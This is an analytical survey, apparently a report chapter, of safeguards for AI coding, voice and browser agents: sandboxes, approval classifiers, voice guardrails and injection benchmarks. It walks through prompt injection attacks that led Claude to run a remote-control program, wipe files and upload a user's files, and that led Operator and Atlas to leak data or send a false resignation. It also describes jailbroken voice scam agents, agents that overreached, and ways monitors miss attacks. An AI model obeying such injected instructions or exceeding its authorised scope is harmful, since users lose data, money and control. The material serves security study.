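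Researchers have since moved from prompts like those in CyberSecEval 2 to tests in which they observe an agent at work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which puts models in containers with deliberate weaknesses, such as wrong settings or excessive privileges. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses. A sandbox that was adequate for the models of 2023 may therefore need closer maintenance now.

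Other tests look for harm in ordinary work. *SABER* (2026) places agents in realistic projects, where resetting a database may be routine on a test system but catastrophic on a live one. It also covers attacks hidden in the files that control how a program is built. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) draws its risk categories partly from problems reported by users of Codex and Claude Code, and pairs each risky task with a harmless one. Without that pairing, an agent too incompetent to do damage would look safe. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) involves no attacker and tests whether agents given harmless requests do more than the user wanted.

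### Approval prompts on developers' machines

Overreach matters more when an agent works on someone's own computer. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, a date inferred from Sawers's *Claude Code gets 'auto mode' to cut approval fatigue*, which places the debut 13 months before March 2026. OpenAI released Codex CLI, a similar tool that runs in a terminal, on 16 April 2025 (Willison, 2025). These agents need a developer's real files and tools to be useful, so neither company could simply run them in a sealed container and discard the contents afterwards.

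Claude Code and Codex CLI both relied at first on approval prompts. Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change them, use the network or run most shell commands, except for a few that Anthropic considered safe, such as one that displays a file. Early versions of Codex CLI had a similar default but also offered a "Full Auto" mode, which dropped the prompts and confined the agent to one directory with no network access.

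| Product | Public release | Main default protection | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter | July 2023 | Isolated environment without internet access | At launch, for every user |
| Codex CLI | April 2025 | Approval prompts | At launch, in Full Auto mode |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Approval prompts | October 2025, optional |

Codex now relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what the agent can do from when it must ask for permission, and developers can set the two separately. OpenAI says that, by default, the command-line version has no network access and can write only inside the current project. The cloud version installs the software it needs with internet access and any passwords the developer has supplied, then deletes the passwords and goes offline before the agent starts work.

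Prompts protect a user only if they appear before anything dangerous happens. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run too early. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and its settings file contained a command to run at startup. Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings. The company does not give separate report and fix dates for each flaw.

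The more general weakness was that people stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic noticed this approval fatigue within weeks of launch, and later found that users accepted about 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say no when a question seemed worth considering.

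By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Such rules are safe only if the commands they permit are narrow. A rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, since Python can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

### Operating-system sandboxes

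Anthropic first responded to approval fatigue in October 2025, with an optional sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox uses isolation features of macOS and Linux to restrict a command and any program it starts. They can change files only in the working directory, and their internet traffic must go through a proxy that permits only approved sites. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent with open internet access could send out a developer's login keys, and one with access to all files could tamper with the system and escape the sandbox.

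The agent didn't need to ask permission within those limits. Anthropic reported that permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal use. This figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic did not publish a matching one for harm prevented. If most of the remaining prompts are requests to leave the sandbox, they should be more worth reading than the ones that disappeared.

A test in February 2026 showed why a limit that doesn't depend on judgement is useful. During a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a check on whether the user wanted the action would not have flagged it. Blocking the outside server or access to the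 credentials file would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instructions.

Attackers can still steal data through an approved site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine had to contact Anthropic's service, so Anthropic was an approved destination. An outside researcher put hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account into a file in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic. Anthropic now rejects traffic carrying any key except the one it issued to that virtual machine.

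Isolation hinders defenders too. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic instead provided event logs, which administrators collect afterwards rather than monitor live. Anthropic's Compliance API did not include transcripts of Claude Code sessions on developers' machines until August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026).

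### Automated approval

Sandboxes need configuring, and some work can't be done inside one. Anthropic released an auto mode for Claude Code in which a classifier answers the permission prompts, first as a preview on the Team plan. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* dates the release to 24 March 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode works. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which first applies a fast filter tuned towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and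 text injected through a web page doesn't reach it. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review for critical systems.

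On 14 August 2026, about 18 months after Claude Code's launch, it nevertheless became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. A downloaded project's settings can't switch it on, which closes a route like the one projects had once used to run commands at startup.

Anthropic justified the change by comparing the classifier with people reviewing permission prompts. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and had less to lose than developers would, so the real gap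 may be smaller, but developers would have to catch far more than the testers did for manual approval to outperform auto mode.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the same models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so almost all of this resistance came from the models, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. It is more informative about Codex, whose equivalent feature, Auto-review, cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

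An independent test gave much worse results for both companies. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, on 128 maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each task, a reference answer defined what the agent was allowed to change.

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
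|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. Each agent proposed its own actions, so the rows aren't a fair comparison of the checkers. The numbers are also small.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because the two tests required different kinds of judgement. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous. In one of the maintenance tasks, an agent asked to delete stale files from a range of experiments also tried to delete a colleague's files. The command looked normal, and the request didn't mention the rule against it. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. A careful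 human colleague might have asked whose files they were, but couldn't have known the rule either.

Using a more capable model as the checker didn't solve this for Codex or Qwen Code, which did no better. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 when Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in every case that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

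The checkers did much better when the request included one added sentence stating whose files and which parts of the system the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's checker now missed 8% of the forbidden ones, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's 20–26%, and all three blocked fewer permitted ones. When the researchers reran the tasks from the start with that sentence included, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

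## Realtime voice, 2024 to 2026

Spoken conversation is harder to check than a shell command, because a caller notices a pause of even a second. A shell command is text, and a computer can wait for the result of a check before running it.

### From three models to one

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. A developer who built a similar chain could check both the transcript and the written reply with a classifier. The classifier could block the transcript, which was the language model's only input, before the model received it, or block the reply before it was read aloud.

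The chain was slow and often lost the speaker's emotion, emphasis and accent. GPT-4o replaced it with a single neural network that takes in audio and produces audio. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person would. Developers can still get a transcript, but it is now made alongside the conversation, so blocking the transcript does not stop the audio.

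OpenAI moderated Advanced Voice Mode, the version of ChatGPT's voice feature that used GPT-4o, by transcribing both sides of the conversation and running its existing text moderation model on the transcripts. It blocked a reply if either side contained harmful language. OpenAI also converted its text safety tests into speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 93% of the spoken tests and 95% of the written ones, so most of its safety training had carried over to speech. But the tests used synthetic speech without the background noise and crosstalk of a real call, and OpenAI scored only the words of the answers.

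During testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a risk that required checking the audio itself. OpenAI built a classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one as the model speaks and ends the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. Audio classifiers were therefore feasible in 2024, at least for a narrow task like comparing two voices.

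### Safeguards in the Realtime API

OpenAI began offering speech-to-speech conversation to all paying developers on 1 October 2024, when it released the Realtime API as a public beta. The API supported function calling from the start, so a voice assistant could place an order during a call. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) named automated monitoring and human review of flagged inputs and outputs as the main protections. The API also reused the audio safety systems from Advanced Voice Mode and offered only six preset voices. Developers had to tell people that they were talking to an AI unless this was obvious. OpenAI reported that its outside testers had found no high-risk gaps that its existing measures didn't cover.

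If monitoring counts as coverage, the coverage lag was zero. Developers did not have to turn anything on. How much the monitoring protected people depends on its speed, which the announcement does not give. A reviewer who reads a flagged call the next day can have the account closed, but it is too late to protect the person who was on that call.

Microsoft, which sold the same model through its Azure cloud service, was stricter with voice than with text. It lets some customers have modified abuse monitoring, but its *OpenAI gpt-4o-realtime-preview* states that full monitoring applies to the voice preview even for them, and that the system stores their prompts and the model's responses. A hospital with modified monitoring for its text applications would have had to accept less privacy for its patients' calls or wait to use the voice model.

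During the beta, OpenAI also limited the largest developers to about 100 simultaneous sessions. OpenAI presented this as a capacity limit, but it would also have slowed anyone who wanted to call thousands of people from one account. OpenAI removed the limit on 3 February 2025.

General availability followed on 28 August 2025, 331 days after the beta. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) described "active classifiers" that could halt a conversation if they detected a violation of the company's rules on harmful content. These classifiers may have been running before then, since Advanced Voice Mode had blocked some replies a year earlier. The lag for automatic halting is therefore at most 331 days and could be zero.

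On the same day, OpenAI let developers connect voice agents to the public telephone network and to remote tools through the Model Context Protocol. Its sample code linked an agent to the payment company Stripe with the approval setting at "never", so the agent could use Stripe's tools without anyone approving each use. Developers often copy sample code. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a more capable voice model that could call several tools at once, but *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) described the active classifiers in the same words as before.

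Developers also have to set up some protections again for voice. They can attach a safety identifier, such as a scrambled user number, to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive user instead of the developer's whole organisation. According to OpenAI's *Realtime and audio*, identifiers sent with text requests do not carry over to voice sessions, where they are recommended but optional.

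### Checking a transcript in time

Developers who want their own rules mostly check transcripts. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, can do this for the model's side of the conversation. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes the process:

1. The model produces its speech and a running transcript of it.
2. After every 100 characters of transcript, the kit runs the developer's check, for example for a banned phrase.
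3. The model goes on speaking while the check runs.
4. If the check fails, the kit cuts the reply off.
5. The kit runs the check once more when the transcript is complete.

This can work because the model usually produces text faster than anyone could speak it. In an invented example, the transcript grows by 60 characters a second, the voice speaks 15 characters a second (roughly 150 words a minute), both start together, and a check takes half a second. Characters 60 to 90 contain something forbidden, which the listener would hear 4 to 6 seconds after the start. The first 100 characters are ready after 1.7 seconds and the check finishes at 2.2 seconds, so the kit stops the voice almost two seconds before it reaches the forbidden part.

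If the developer had set the check to run every 500 characters to save money, the verdict would have come after 8.8 seconds, and the listener would already have heard the whole forbidden passage.

Even at the default setting, a guardrail can act too late on short replies. For example, a support agent that is not allowed to promise refunds might say "Yes, we'll refund you". The transcript is complete after about a third of a second, and the verdict arrives half a second later. The guardrail then stops the reply, but the caller has already heard "Yes, we'll re".

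It is harder to check what the user says, because the model can start to reply before the transcript of the user's words is ready. If transcription takes half a second and GPT-4o responds in its average 0.32 seconds, the answer has begun before there is anything to check. The alternative is to make the model wait. LiteLLM, software that passes requests between an application and an AI provider, does this in four steps, set out in LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*:

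1. When a session opens, LiteLLM turns off the model's automatic replies.
2. The user speaks, and OpenAI detects the end of the speech and transcribes it.
3. LiteLLM runs its check on the transcript.
4. If the transcript passes, LiteLLM tells the model to answer. Otherwise it cancels any reply in progress and has the model speak a warning.

Transcription adds half a second and the check adds 0.3 seconds, so the user waits about 1.1 seconds for each answer instead of 0.32. Companies adopted speech-to-speech models largely to avoid such pauses, which is probably why this kind of check isn't standard.

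LiteLLM's example blocks phrases such as "system update" to catch callers who pretend to give the model new instructions. It would also block an employee calling the IT helpdesk about a system update. The spoken warning in the example names the phrase that triggered it, so an attacker learns what to reword. LiteLLM says the model never processes a blocked instruction, but the steps it lists do not include deleting the caller's audio from the session. If the audio stays there, it could still influence the model's next answer.

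Only LiteLLM's own content filter supports this kind of check. If a developer selects another company's guardrail, LiteLLM logs an error and starts without it, leaving the voice sessions unprotected. A developer who doesn't read the startup log could easily believe the guardrail is on.

### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o partly because such speech may have more effect spoken than written, but the classifier it used received only a transcript of the user's request. A transcript leaves out the speaker's voice, which may be the only difference between a neighbour's friendly "I know where you live" and a threat. It also can't show whether the speaker sounds like a child or a particular real person.

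Transcripts also contain mistakes. In a chained system, the filter and the language model received the same transcription errors. A speech-to-speech model processes the audio directly, while a separate model transcribes it for the user's transcript, so the two can interpret the same words differently. OpenAI advises developers to treat that transcript as a rough guide to what the user said. An attacker could look for sounds that the voice model interprets correctly but the transcription model garbles, and a transcript filter would then check the wrong words.

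The transcript of the model's own speech may also be unreliable. *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum active in August 2025, concerned extra audio that did not appear in the transcription. A user report doesn't establish how often this happens, but a guardrail that only receives text would miss any such audio.

Dependence on text also limits the records. If someone interrupts the model, the Agents SDK doesn't keep a final transcript of that reply, and by default it doesn't store audio in its local history. A developer investigating a complaint may find that the record is least complete at the moment the caller objected.

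OpenAI's general moderation service still doesn't accept audio, so it has not closed this gap. Developers can send it transcripts, as they could when the Realtime API launched, but the lag for the sound itself has lasted more than two years so far.

A product sold as audio moderation may analyse only text. Stream's *Audio Moderation*, a service for apps with voice messages, transcribes each recording and classifies the transcript. It does this after the upload so that users don't have to wait. This is reasonable for voice messages, which a moderator can remove later, but it would be too late for a live call.

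### Models that listen while they speak

A check like LiteLLM's depends on the user finishing a turn. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users GPT-Live, a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening or interrupt. Such a conversation may have no clear gap between the user's words and the model's answer in which to run a check.

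OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published the same day, describes safeguards made for this. The system checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If it detects something unsafe, it can steer the model towards a different answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. This range of responses should make false alarms less disruptive than if the system could only halt the session. For ChatGPT users, the coverage lag for GPT-Live was zero.

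OpenAI also improved its testing by using real recordings from people who had agreed to share them and choosing cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. GPT-Live generally did as well or better. Its score on emotional reliance, or users coming to depend on the model, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but OpenAI did not find the drop statistically significant. Testers also attacked the model with its outer safeguards removed, using scams, impersonation, childlike voices and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no success rates for the attacks.

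Developers got GPT-Live on 10 September 2026, 64 days after ChatGPT users. Unlike the earlier Realtime API announcements, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) has no section on safety. The omission doesn't mean that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring. But part of the July assessment does not automatically apply to the API, because GPT-Live hands difficult work to another model and the system card relies on that model's safety training. In ChatGPT that model is OpenAI's, but developers using the API can choose one from another company.

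They can also apply for custom voices. In 2025 OpenAI described preset voices as a way to prevent impersonation, so for these customers it now has to rely on the application process instead.

OpenAI added one protection that works on sound. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, a signal that software can detect. Anyone can check a supported audio file for the watermark with OpenAI's public tool. This could help a bank or the police examine a recording, but it is little use to someone who has just answered the phone.

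### Voice agents and phone scams

In the same month that the Realtime API launched, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) showed how such calls could work. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, they connected GPT-4o's voice to five web browser tools for actions such as opening a page or filling in a field. The program took 1,051 lines of code, most of them for handling live audio. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle login details, but a standard jailbreak prompt, a text written to get around a model's refusals, overcame this.

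The researchers tried five scams five times each and played the victim themselves. They checked the results on real websites, and in the bank scam they confirmed that money had moved. The actions, times and costs below cover successful calls only.

| Scam | Successes in 5 calls | Browser actions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
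| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank | 1 | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Posing as a tax official to get a gift card | 1 | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

Overall, 9 of the 25 calls succeeded (36%). The best and worst scams differ by only two successful calls, so their ranking means little. Costs are low even with failures included. If each failed bank call cost as much as the successful one, a completed transfer would cost about $12.50.

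The victim in these calls was deliberately gullible, and Fang and colleagues did not test whether the agent could persuade a real one. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, describes later work that partly addresses this gap. In controlled experiments, ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues, got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. The paper also describes Badhe's ScamAgent, which splits a malicious goal into smaller steps over several turns to get past guardrails that check each prompt separately.

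The guardrails in the Agents SDK and LiteLLM would not help here, because the scammer is the developer and would leave them out. That leaves the provider's own monitoring, but it is difficult to tell the scam from a real call by the words alone. In the bank call, the scam agent politely explained that there had been unusual activity and asked the customer to verify their identity, much as a real bank's agent might. The scam becomes clear in the next step, when the agent types the customer's password into the bank's public login page. A monitor that receives the tool calls along with the words would have much better evidence than one that receives only a transcript. The study does not report whether OpenAI's monitoring flagged any of the 25 calls.

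For many of the scams, most failures came from misheard details such as a username or password. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to developers, which recognizes letters and numbers more reliably, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). This helps with taking down passwords as well as order numbers, so the success rates from 2024 probably understate what a current model could do if it agreed to take part, though newer models may refuse more often.

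A scammer doesn't need a speech-to-speech model. ViKing combines language models with speech synthesis and telephone equipment, much like the older chained systems. Someone who built such a system from models running on their own computers would not use the Realtime API, so OpenAI could not monitor their calls.

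## Computer use and browser agents, 2024 to 2026

The scam agents that Fang and colleagues built in 2024 could act only through five browser tools. In October of that year, Anthropic released a model that could in principle operate any program with a window, because it used the screen, mouse and keyboard much as a person does. Computer use works as a loop:

1. The user describes a task. The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request.
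2. The model works out from the picture what to do next.
3. It returns an action, such as a click at a certain position, some text to type or a key to press.
4. The software carries out the action.
5. The software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model considers the task finished.

To click a button, the model has to calculate how many pixels the button is from the edges of the screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't do this reliably, as Willison noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). The model receives only screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

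A single screenshot may contain an advertisement, a stranger's email and the user's own document. The model can't ignore every instruction on the screen, because ordinary software is full of legitimate ones, such as the date format required on a form or the prompt to press "Next" in an installer. The model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write one that appears to belong.

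### The beta of October 2024

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024, with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers had to provide the computer, though Anthropic offered a ready-made container for testing. The model was slow and made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that during the filming of a coding demonstration, Claude switched from the task to looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the model scored 14.9%, against 7.7% for the next best model of its kind and 70–75% for people.

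Anthropic warned in its documentation that Claude would sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. It advised running the model in a dedicated virtual machine, limiting its access to sensitive data, restricting its internet access to the sites it needs, and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks. Willison (2024) quoted these precautions the next day.

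Anthropic had also trained Claude to resist prompt injection and built classifiers to flag users who misused it. Because a US election was two weeks away, the company monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

The coverage lag was therefore zero, if any kind of safeguard counts. But training only makes an injection less likely to work, and the classifiers Anthropic described were aimed at malicious users, not malicious web pages. Developers had to take their own precautions to limit the damage from a successful injection, as they had with function calling. Anthropic released the beta anyway, arguing that it was better to deal with these problems while models were still fairly weak.

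### Two attacks within days

In Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, Rehberger describes testing whether a web page could make Claude hand over control of its computer. He set up a server of the kind attackers use to control compromised machines, and put a program online that would connect a computer to it. He then had Claude visit a page containing injected instructions.

Rehberger's first attempts relied on Claude downloading the program with a shell command, which Claude refused to do because the address was untrusted. He then presented the program as a support tool with an ordinary download link, and Claude clicked the link in Firefox. When Claude couldn't find the downloaded file, it searched for it with a shell command, made it executable and ran it, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine.

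The second attack came from HiddenLayer, an AI security company, on 24 October. In *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, Martin (2024) used Anthropic's container and placed a PDF in the user's folder. The user asked Claude to open the PDF and follow its instructions for setting up some software. These instructions included a command to delete every file on the system. Claude identified the command as dangerous and stopped. Martin then disguised the command and added a claim that the machine was a virtual environment for security testing. This time Claude ran the command and wiped the container's file system.

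Both researchers attacked their own test machines, and neither reported how often the attack worked. Martin's test also somewhat favoured the attacker, because the user had asked Claude to follow the document. HiddenLayer sells software to detect such injections and recommends it in the same article. Still, both attacks succeeded after simple changes to attempts that Claude had refused, so its refusals offered little protection against a persistent attacker.

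Anthropic's precautions would have offered more protection. Restricting internet access to a few approved sites would have blocked Rehberger's download unless his server was one of them. Martin's command ran inside a container, which a developer could replace in minutes, but the same command could have destroyed years of work on someone's everyday computer.

### Operator's layers of defence

Concerns about prompt injection reportedly delayed OpenAI's equivalent, Operator. The Decoder reported in January 2025 that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. Operator came out on 23 January, 93 days after Anthropic's beta, as a research preview for subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive personal plan. It worked only in a web browser.

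OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes safeguards against harmful user requests, model mistakes, and websites that attack the model. Several safeguards addressed more than one of these risks. Operator refused certain high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions, and OpenAI blocked it from some websites. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

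Operator was also supposed to ask for confirmation before any action with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes on 100 ordinary tasks. Five were serious or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. Confirmations protect people only if they read them, and users of Claude Code later approved almost every request they saw.

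OpenAI tested the model's resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios in which attacks had succeeded against earlier versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios with no safeguards, 47% when written instructions were the only safeguard, and 23% against the final version, which OpenAI had made more robust. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures and considered only one truly concerning.

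A second model, the prompt injection monitor, examined the screen as Operator worked and paused the task if it detected a suspected attack. It caught 76 of 77 attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Being able to update a monitor this quickly is an advantage over having to retrain the main model, but the 99% probably includes attacks the monitor had just been adjusted to catch.

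The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. If a task involves 50 screens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless interruption is about 15%. Real attacks are presumably rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, there would be about 34 false alarms for every real attack, and users might learn to dismiss the warnings.

When Operator launched, Willison was sceptical and expected people to find new attacks that worked. He advised starting a fresh session for each task so that Operator would not stay logged in to sites from earlier tasks. On 17 February, 25 days after the launch, Willison (2025) described a successful attack by Rehberger. Injected instructions made Operator open a Hacker News account the user was logged in to, find the private email address there, and type it into a text box on another page. A web page can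 read text as someone types it, so a confirmation that appears only when a form is submitted may come too late.

OpenAI made the model available to selected developers on 11 March 2025 and carried over the checks for injection and sensitive sites. The coverage lag for these checks was zero in both products. But developers could write the model's standing instructions, which made its refusals easier to get around, and could connect it to a whole computer instead of a browser. OpenAI offered a container for this purpose and recommended human oversight.

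On 23 May OpenAI replaced the model in Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. According to OpenAI (2025), the new model failed 20% of the cases in the injection test, compared with 23% for the old one, and asked for confirmation 94% of the time. OpenAI did not change the monitor, which it called the primary layer of defence, and did not make the new model available to developers.

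### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. An attacker who injected instructions could therefore reach more private data and had more ways to send it out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the percentage of injection attacks that ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator resisted in the visual browser.

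| Type of attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Stealing data the agent must first fetch | 58 | 75 | 67 |

The new agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring distractions but worse at resisting data theft. These results are for the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, which included automated monitors, confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI also added limits that didn't depend on the model noticing an attack. It turned off ChatGPT's memory so an attacker couldn't extract anything from it, and restricted the terminal's internet access largely to downloading images and certain datasets.

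Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, followed in October 2025. OpenAI launched it without audit logs and has since retired it. Its agent worked in the user's own browser, where people stay logged in to their email, bank and work accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a watch mode and a "logged-out mode", in which the agent acted without access to the user's accounts.

Users soon posted working attacks. One hid a "copy to clipboard" action in a web page's buttons, so a click by the agent could replace whatever the user had last copied. A monitor that examines the screen can't detect the hidden action because a screenshot shows only the button.

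In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more systematic way to find attacks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to build a model that attacks the browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection and tests it on a simulated agent. It then reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

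In one attack found this way, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. After the update, the agent spotted this injection and warned the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. A company spokesperson would not say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, and one blocked demonstration is weak evidence that it had.

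### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic published more numbers for its browser extension, which it offered to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as purchases. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated material.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports tests on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, an email said that the security team required the user's messages to be deleted, and Claude deleted them without asking. With the safeguards, 11.2% succeeded, which Anthropic called an improvement on its existing computer-use tool, then ten months old. Anthropic ran these tests in an autonomous mode that skipped most confirmations, so a user who read every confirmation request would have been safer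 than the figures suggest.

In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. The attacks used text that a person would probably never notice, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title.

By November 2025 Anthropic had a stronger test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The other three models showed the same pattern, so the pilot's safeguards had done little against this attacker. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk, and it made the extension available to all Max subscribers.

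The improved safeguards included classifiers that scan web content before Claude acts on it. If a classifier detects a likely prompt injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and may check with the user.

By August 2026 the extension was available on every paid plan, and Claude no longer needed the user's approval for each action. Instead, a classifier approved or blocked each one, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Claude Code's classifier didn't receive tool results, but the extension's classifier received the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic. The screenshot was probably necessary for predicting what a click would do, but it meant that an attacker's text could reach the classifier as well as the agent.

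### Why the published rates do not form a trend

Listed in order, the published success rates for attacks seem to fall steadily until the last two rows.

| Date | System | Test | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 31 scenarios that fooled earlier versions | 62% | 23% |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3) | Same scenarios | Not given | 20% |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
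| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 in Chrome | Automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
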